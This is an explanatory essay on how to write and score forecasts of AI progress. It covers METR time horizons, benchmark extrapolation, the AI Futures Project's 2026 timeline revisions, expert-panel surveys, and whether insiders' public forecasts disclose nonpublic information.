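Greenblatt expected progress three to four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look like the table's row for March. He also said that if June 2026 went roughly as the table describes, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. Committing to an update in advance is useful because it stops a forecaster from deciding afterwards that the evidence was unimportant.

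#### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The deadline has not passed, but progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. By extending METR's trend, he projected a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% for the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both by May. Greenblatt also guessed that the tasks AI can handle inside a company are about half as long as those it can handle in METR's collection. A 16-hour horizon would then correspond to a full eight-hour working day, as in the March row of the table.

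The June row is much harder to check. Two weeks of work inside a company would be about 160 hours on METR's scale, ten times the level at which METR was already running short of tasks. Greenblatt had warned that this might happen by the end of the year.

Forecasters can also check their predictions against estimates of AI research acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic using METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration. This estimate is uncertain because METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to three times. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI would have to make engineers ten times faster to speed up overall progress by 70%, and he gave that only a 15% chance by the end of 2026. If the factor of 1.7 is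 right, either something he thought unlikely has happened or AI is helping with more than engineering.

However, the December row has not come true. People still direct the development of Anthropic's models, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a report on the company's filing to investors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic itself described large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI a more demanding milestone. If they are right, Anthropic's forecast will probably miss its deadline, though perhaps only by months. Greenblatt's 6% looks too low in hindsight, even though his doubt about the date may prove justified.

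### "90 percent of the code"

Also in March 2025, Amodei said in an interview that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He gave a number and a deadline, September 2025 at the latest, but he didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as code.

| Reading | Autumn 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Failed | No comparable figure |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Failed, at roughly 50% | Over 80% in May 2026; apparently over 90% in September 2026 |
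| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff run once | Possibly true, but hard to measure | True, by the leadership's estimate |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | True | – |

The forecast was wrong by a wide margin on its broadest reading. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough source, but these estimates would have to be far too low for the forecast to be right on this reading.

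The figures for Anthropic in autumn 2025 come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, where Greenblatt sets out a rule for judging the claim. He counts merged code of the kind that employees write or might have written. This includes code that nobody would have bothered to write before AI, as long as people sometimes write that sort of thing. He leaves out code that AI systems produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts. By this rule, Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true nine to 15 months after Amodei made it.

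Europa Press reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, 18 months after the interview and a year after the deadline. Whether Anthropic met Greenblatt's rule that month depends on what it counts as a contribution. Its figure of over 80% for May covered only lines merged into production, while its leadership's estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experiments. The May figure slightly understates Claude's share because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

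A narrower claim came true earlier but means less. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code. As an enthusiastic engineer building an AI coding tool, he is the kind of person most likely to reach 100% first.

Without a rule set in advance, the forecaster could choose afterwards how to interpret the prediction. In October 2025 Amodei said his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within 12 months, and his critics often quote this as if he had said it would.

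Even in a perfectly defined forecast, the share of code that AI writes would have been a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. AI makes it easy to produce low-value code, which raises the percentage without adding much useful output. According to Europa Press, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's progress only doubled. Greenblatt would prefer forecasts about which engineering tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up engineers. Those matter more but are harder to measure. A forecaster who can't measure them may do best to predict something countable and explain how loosely it is connected to them.

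### Questions that went wrong

Careful question-writers make mistakes too, as a survey by AI Digest shows. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later published a review of the results.

In one question, respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the current rate of earning projected over a year. The organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, about $5 billion less than tripling $6.4 billion. The outdated figure could explain only part of the error, since the true figure was $30.4 billion. Some respondents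 may also have predicted total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used the annualised figure, two clearly used the full-year total and the rest were too vague to classify.

Other starting figures went out of date while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the figures only several weeks after opening the survey, and some respondents had already reasoned from the old ones. A survey that stays open for weeks should record when each person answered and which figures they saw.

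The answers were not always final either. After Epoch AI published its review, it raised the result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%, so a forecasting question needs a date after which corrections no longer count. The result for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better if anyone had tested them. The answer to a question about "the best score" therefore depends partly on who runs the tests. Stating the range of possible scores would also have helped, because some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the apparent maximum.

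The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers had to void the question. Persuasion by AI still mattered, but the organisers had tied the question to one company's categories without a fallback. They could have named an outside test or a panel of judges to settle the question if those categories changed.

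The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a usable question but misreported the answers. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is wrong in two ways. First, a scenario can be the closest of the three without coming true. Second, a share of votes is not a probability. An analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. A panellist who was almost certain that 30% of colleagues would choose a scenario and one who was barely confident of that would both have answered 30%, so nobody can work out the probabilities from the answers. Readers pointed this out in November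 2025, and the Institute corrected the wording.

### A vague claim, rewritten

Take the sentence "AI will soon handle week-long software projects on its own." It sounds clear, but a supporter and a sceptic could both claim to have been right about it. Going through the same seven points changes it as follows:

1. *Event.* "Handle" becomes "complete successfully", and a week becomes 40 hours of work for a skilled person. The model must be one that the public can use, since outsiders cannot check the others.
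2. *Measure.* METR's time horizon fits the event, at 80% success because "handle" suggests reliability. The forecast will follow whichever task collection METR is using at the time.
3. *Source.* METR's own published estimate decides, and a company's claim about its model does not.
4. *Deadline.* "Soon" becomes 31 December 2027, and METR must have published the estimate by then.
5. *Probability.* Suppose the forecaster settles on 60%. That number has to allow for METR testing the model late as well as for AI falling short.
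6. *Condition.* The forecaster wants to predict technical progress, so a long deliberate slowdown makes the forecast void. The text says how long, and how many companies it must affect.
7. *Fallback.* METR may lack tasks that are long enough, so the forecaster names three judges in advance.

The result is longer and much less quotable:

> There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2027 METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a publicly available AI model, using its current task collection. A result reported only as "at least 40 hours" counts as yes. If METR has stopped publishing time horizons or cannot measure ones that long, three judges named today will decide by 31 March 2028 whether a publicly available model had reached that time horizon, using evidence that was public on 31 December 2027. The forecast is void if, before it comes true, a law or joint agreement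 stops at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from training or releasing stronger models for three months or more.

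## Estimating when progress is fast and timelines are short

The rewritten forecast above gives a 60% chance that METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027. The 60% was only an example, but a forecaster could estimate the probability from data. METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Going from three hours to 40 takes about 3.7 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they have since the middle of 2024, they will reach 40 hours in July 2027. If they go back to doubling every seven months, they will get there in June 2028, after the forecast's deadline.

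### What short timelines change

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes more easily when a forecast is near-term, because they still remember their reasoning when the outcome is known. But near-term forecasts also go out of date quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey on 20 April 2026, it told panellists that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure for Mythos Preview that was twice as long. Starting from half the true figure will usually spoil a forecast about December, though a forecast about 2050 may still hold up.

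Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure progress before the forecast date arrives. METR's longest task took people 30 hours, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon of 40 hours. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the one remaining problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that at least one AI has solved each problem, though no single model has necessarily solved them all. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI has since built from 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Its scores form a new series, so forecasters can't simply use them to extend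 the old trend line.

Public evidence also lags behind the models companies have internally. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it and more than ten weeks before METR published the model's time horizon. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon of the best internal model would grow by about half in ten weeks. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to forecast the best model that exists or the best one outsiders have measured.

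AI now does some of the research used to build new AI models. Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. If each new model helps developers build the next one sooner, the trend line will underestimate progress, and forecasters disagree about the size of the error.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

Forecasters can extrapolate a time horizon by dividing the months until the deadline by the doubling time, then doubling the present horizon that many times. Over the eight months from April to December 2026, a three-hour horizon would grow to 6.6 hours with a seven-month doubling time (1.14 doublings), or to 12 hours with a four-month doubling time (two doublings).

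The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. Someone who dates the three-hour figure to February, when Anthropic began using the model, adds ten months of growth and gets 8 or 17 hours, depending on the growth rate. Someone who starts in April from the previous record of 1.5 hours gets 3.3 or 6. All four are honest extrapolations, but the highest is about five times the lowest. Fitting a line through many models is safer than starting from the latest record, because a record-breaking model is more likely than most to have scored well by luck or to be unusually large.

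A 12-hour horizon would still not mean that AI can do 12 hours of anybody's job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios held, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to about 20 minutes of real work. The comparison is rough because the long horizons are extrapolations, but it is a good reason to forecast only the horizon METR will report, and to argue separately about what that horizon means for employment or research.

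### Extrapolating a percentage

A benchmark score measured as a percentage cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. Scores usually rise slowly while most problems are too hard, quickly once the typical problem comes within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. Ho and colleagues based the method behind the ECI on this S-shaped curve. They assume that the *log-odds* of a model's score rise in proportion to its capability, and they find that the capability of the best models has risen roughly linearly over time. Together, these imply that the log-odds of the best score should rise by about the same amount each year.

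The odds are the share of problems a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Adding the same amount to the log-odds each year multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when AI Digest opened its survey at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI puts it at 40.7% a year later.

1. A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.020.
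2. A score of 40.7% means odds of 40.7 to 59.3, or 0.686.
3. The odds therefore grew by a factor of about 34.
4. Growth by the same factor in 2026 would bring the odds to about 23, which is a score of 96%.

A straight line through the same two scores gives 79% for the end of 2026 and an impossible 118% for the end of 2027.

But the 2% was soon out of date, because o3 reached 24% while the survey was open. From 24% to 40.7%, the odds grew only 2.2-fold, and another 2.2-fold increase would give about 60%. For the calendar year 2025, 24% is the better starting point, because the 96% forecast counts a jump from the last days of 2024 as part of a normal year's progress.

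The best score reported for September 2026 was about 94%, close to the less careful forecast of 96%, but it comes from a different version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a major update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Correcting a wrong answer can raise a model's score even if the model is no better. In the extreme case where every flawed problem had been unanswerable, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version. The real effect was probably much smaller, but the update was so large that judging whether 60% or 96% was the better forecast would require comparing the same models on both versions.

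Ceilings matter on other benchmarks too. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, partly because respondents expected rapid gains on the steep part of the curve, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved only 87% of the problems, and other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. If forecasters know that a test's ceiling is near 90%, they should measure progress towards 90% rather than 100%.

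### The recent trend or the long-run trend

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gives a doubling time for horizons of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates from a short window reflect a change of pace sooner, but they use fewer models, so one unusual result can distort the trend. Choosing a window is easier if the forecaster has some idea why the pace changed.

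Todd tried this in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a weak period. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. AI might have been learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Or AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Progress should stay fast if either of the last two explanations is right, and otherwise return to its earlier pace. Todd thought a fluke or a big training run most likely, and said METR should find an 80% horizon of around six hours if the jump was real.

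METR found three, which supported the cautious reading, but in November it concluded from broader evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Todd's test was a good one, but its result was misleading, perhaps because METR's tasks were already too easy to separate the best models. Todd has since found that his 2025 figures, which continued the trend to the end of 2026, underestimated the pace of progress.

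A trend can also look faster because the tasks used to measure it have changed. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because they switched to METR's new collection of tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models on both collections. Each doubling on the old collection corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that rate, a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old collection becomes 4.6 months on the new one, with no change in the models. Because the sample is so small, the effect could plausibly be almost zero or large enough to explain the whole revision. The new collection may well be more accurate, but anyone comparing a doubling time from 2025 with one from 2026 should first check that both come from the same tasks.

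A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold can assign a probability to each. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the four-month trend continues and a 30% chance that the seven-month trend returns. On the fast trend, horizons reach 40 hours six months before the deadline, so she gives the forecast an 80% chance of coming true, allowing for delays in testing. On the slow trend, she gives it 10%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. Someone who disagrees can then say whether they dispute the 70%, the 80% or the 10%.

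### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

AI Futures Project's public forecasts show how quickly such estimates can move. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027. In November 2026 the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive during 2027.

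Some of this movement came from data and some from judgement. In April, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. That shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time. Nobody knows what the right threshold is. By August, the group called this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method and doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough.

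#### The August model

The group's preferred replacement was *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling of the uplift minus 1 every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 therefore takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

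All three inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. The study probably underestimated uplift, since people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 delays it to May 2029.

The group also built versions of its full model that used time horizons and company revenue, and was surprised that all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result, though the AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote to its post that the authors may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs. Agreement between methods is weak evidence when the same few people choose the inputs for all of them. Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again.

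The other two authors corrected for errors they could not identify. Lifland moved his median later because his instinct to do so with the group's earlier model had turned out well. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Leaving out such corrections amounts to assuming that the model is right, even though the corrections look arbitrary.

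#### The November model

The November revision is about the superhuman AI researcher. The definition depends on whether a company would choose AI over the best human team, so no benchmark score can settle it, and no company will ever face exactly that choice. Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in six ways:

| Method | What it is based on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's growing skill at judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
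| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each extra point of capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software in a feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
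| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that agree with METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they predict progress that is too slow if automating research does accelerate it. If the staff's estimates are exaggerated, the methods that use them would predict progress that is too fast. Nearly all the methods also depend on evidence from one company, so their errors would tend to be correlated.

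The February date comes from the group's full model. The group ran it with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because the acceleration then looked more gradual. Such an acceleration had seemed unlikely in August, with a chance below 4%, so the filtered forecast relies on a small and extreme part of the model's original range of outcomes.

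A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have doubted METR's figure. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the report would raise the probability of a real acceleration only to 25%. The group instead concluded that its model had been wrong, which is reasonable because METR's finding fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own pace, as Mowshowitz pointed out. But a model that had just misjudged the present is poorly suited to picking a month in 2027, so February deserves the least weight of the dates in the table.

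The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. Applying METR's guess of 80% for AI's share of the speedup to both ends of that range gives an AI-driven factor of between 1.1 and 2.5.

#### Objections to the November forecast

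Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew doubtful. One objection concerns *experimental compute*, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas before training a full model. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as the trend predicts, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase its experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. Part of that increase would then be an indirect effect of AI, but it would still matter for the forecast because a company can't keep increasing its computing power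 faster than its own trend.

Tadepalli also checks the staff's estimates against what they would imply. Anthropic's informal polls reached an uplift of 12 in October 2026. Even an uplift of 7 would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which few of those researchers would believe. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of only 1.3, and to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answers exclude whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

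Another objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. People with long timelines mostly doubt this step because they expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect however good the researcher is. METR studied only AI research at Anthropic, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

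Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position, putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also gives the best reason for wide error bars, which is that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the forecast dates dramatically. The evidence for the direction of the group's revision is stronger than the evidence for the specific year.

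### An audit of the evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found the data inadequate and wrote an audit of it instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have public figures for both time horizon and training compute, so there is little data for the natural approach of plotting one against the other and extrapolating to the next generation of data centres. Developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing training compute, and none of the 35 open models in the sample has a METR time horizon. Forecasters can't treat these gaps as random, because they result from what companies choose to disclose.

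The evidence also comes from very few sources. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally important sources. Because METR's results share tasks and methods, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa wishes other organisations ran overlapping programmes, but does not blame METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible. The most influential new evidence since August, the report on Anthropic, also came from METR.

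The audit, one person's work on a hand-picked sample, shows how much a dated forecast depends on assumptions, but not that the trends are false. Costa recommends treating the forecast as a claim about a particular version of a particular test and publishing the details, including how the forecaster joined old scores to new ones, what tools and computing budget the models had, and how many independent sources there are. Linking two versions reliably would require far more models tested on both than exist today. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion between METR's old and new collections would take about 31 such models.

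### The expert panel's slower expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress than the AI Futures Project. In its eighth survey, in spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Superforecasters said 3.5 and the public said 3. Starting from the 1.5 hours that the panellists were given, the long-run trend of doubling every seven months would also reach 3.4 hours by 31 December, while doubling every four months would reach 6.4.

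The panel's later dates imply even slower progress. The median expert's date for reaching eight hours is 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 takes about 1.2 doublings, so each would take well over two years, at least four times as long as in the long-run trend. Some experts may expect a slowdown or doubt that METR will be able to measure such long tasks. The two medians can also come from different people, so perhaps no panellist holds both views. Still, anyone who answers several questions about one trend should check that the answers are consistent.

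The panel's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for general-purpose AI differ by decades. The typical superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the typical superforecaster expected it in 2047, three years before the experts' median. Differences in definition explain little of the gap, since the Project's milestone, AI that beats the top experts, requires more skill than the panel's AGI. But the Project's forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns, while the panel's includes them, and the Project had seen METR's November report.

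The panel has been moving slowly in the same direction. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The panel's caution deserves little weight in forecasts of next year's time horizons, because measured time horizons had nearly passed its forecast within weeks, but more in forecasts of AGI, which depends on many things that no benchmark measures.

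### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now also ask an AI. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasting systems equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. General models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. An AI system can repeat a forecast daily, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, by which time a near-term AI forecast may need redoing.

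Its record on standard questions may not carry over to other kinds. A *conditional* question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for instance whether horizons will reach 40 hours if no government intervenes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI systems have improved since then but still trail the top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

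*Causal* questions are even harder. Suppose AI progress is slower in worlds where governments restrict it. The restrictions may have caused the slowdown, or governments may have found it easier to restrict an industry that was already struggling. Nobody can rerun history to find out which, so the Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

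Forecasters have particular trouble with AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, although some experts dispute that it poses a special problem. In summer 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

AI systems that make forecasts are least proven on conditional questions and questions about AI progress, and a forecast of AI capabilities that assumes no deliberate slowdown is both. They are more useful for the ordinary questions that the forecast depends on, such as whether METR will publish a new estimate before the deadline or whether Congress will pass a law that delays the next model. A human forecaster can give those questions to an AI system, rerun them whenever the news changes, and choose the trend herself.

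## Whether a public forecast gives away nonpublic information

People who work at AI companies can use nonpublic evidence to choose between trends. Suppose an engineer spends a month using her company's next model and then posts that time horizons will keep doubling every four months. She doesn't name the model or quote any test results, but readers who know where she works may learn something about the model.

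In 2024, the year it dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI apparently worried that a forecast could give away nonpublic information. Aschenbrenner had shared a planning document with outside researchers. By his account, OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information because of a line about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his reply that the date was already public. He also says OpenAI told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a security memo he had sent to board members. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* notes that OpenAI disagrees with how he describes its work.

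The argument that such a forecast discloses something runs as follows:

1. Some forecasters have seen unreleased results.
2. What they have seen changes what they say in public.
3. Their readers know that they have seen such results.
4. Readers can therefore infer the results, at least roughly, from the forecast.

### Testing the premises

Some forecasters have clearly seen unreleased results. For example, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. But employees of an AI company have not necessarily seen its best results. Companies keep some projects from most of their staff, and employees learn about competitors' work mainly through rumour. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck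 Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider like himself and the company's chief executive.

Some evidence also suggests that private results change what people say. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, but after months with the company's confidential data, most of the staff on the assessment concluded that it had happened. Forecasts by company employees are harder to interpret. Many employees expected rapid progress before they joined, which is partly why they joined, and their employers benefit when the public expects it too. These employees might make the same predictions whether the latest internal model was very good or disappointing.

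Readers are often wrong about who has access. In January 2025, several anonymous Twitter accounts that presented themselves as OpenAI insiders hinted that a new model had frightened the company's researchers, and later that superintelligence was weeks away. Thane Ruthenis, who investigated the episode on the Alignment Forum, found no proof that the people behind the accounts worked at OpenAI, and no employee posting under a real name who had joined in. He had believed for a while that something might be happening, and he advised others who had shortened their timelines because of the supposed leaks to undo the change. He couldn't rule out that OpenAI had organised the campaign, but even then the posts would have been poor evidence of a breakthrough.

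The conclusion also assumes that readers know what the forecaster would have said if she had seen nothing unusual, which the list leaves out. Readers need to know this to work backwards from her forecast.

### Working the inference with numbers

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a company is about to reveal a capability jump. An insider there would publicly predict a jump 80% of the time if she had seen one, and 30% of the time even if she had not, because she is fairly optimistic. In 100 such situations, the company has a jump in 20, and she predicts it in 16 of them. She also predicts one in 24 of the other 80. Of her 40 predictions, 16 are right, so a reader who sees her prediction should raise the probability from 20% to 40%.

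The same calculation works for other people and other signals. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the starting probability is always 20%.

| What readers see | How often it happens if there is a jump | How often it happens if there is none | Readers' new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insider predicts a jump | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| A habitual optimist with access predicts a jump | 90% | 80% | 22% |
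| Someone without access predicts a jump | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| The insider makes no prediction | 20% | 70% | 7% |
| The habitual optimist suddenly stops posting | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| An employee who usually denies false rumours refuses to comment | 100% | 10% | 71% |

Readers learn from the difference between the two middle columns. The habitual optimist sounds the most confident but reveals almost nothing, because he would probably have said the same thing whatever he knew. Someone without access to nonpublic information can't reveal any, although she may change readers' minds with a good argument from public facts.

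Even after the insider's prediction, a jump is still less likely than not. But small disclosures add up. If a second insider with the same habits makes the same prediction, and isn't just repeating the first, the probability rises from 40% to 64%. A precise forecast can also reveal much more than a vague one. Plenty of people would predict "a big jump soon" without having seen anything, but few would predict an 80% time horizon of exactly 22 hours by March.

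How much a forecast discloses also depends on who reads it. A competitor who has followed an engineer's posts for years, and has heard rumours about her current project, can infer more from one sentence than the general public can.

### Silence, denials and changes of tone

An insider can also give away information by saying nothing. In the table, the probability of a jump falls to 7% when the insider is silent, because she usually speaks up when she has seen one. It rises to 56% when the habitual optimist is silent, because his employer may have asked him to stop. Readers who don't know a person's habits can't tell which way to interpret silence, which may also have an ordinary cause, such as a holiday or a new communications policy.

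Denials have a similar problem. If an employee denies every false rumour, her first "no comment" is close to a confirmation. The usual remedy is to refuse to comment on any rumour, true or false. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that even confirming that they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. For example, an evaluator who says she is not testing the models of four out of five companies gives listeners reason to think she is testing the fifth's. In the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably so that they could withdraw without the public finding out.

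A narrow denial leaves readers wondering about whatever the speaker did not deny. In January 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained about "vague AI hype on social media" and said that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence. His statement contradicted the wildest claims, but readers could still suspect a smaller breakthrough.

In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy set a threshold at two, so it had a reason to mention that number, but a suspicious reader might still have guessed that the true figure was close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private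 version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

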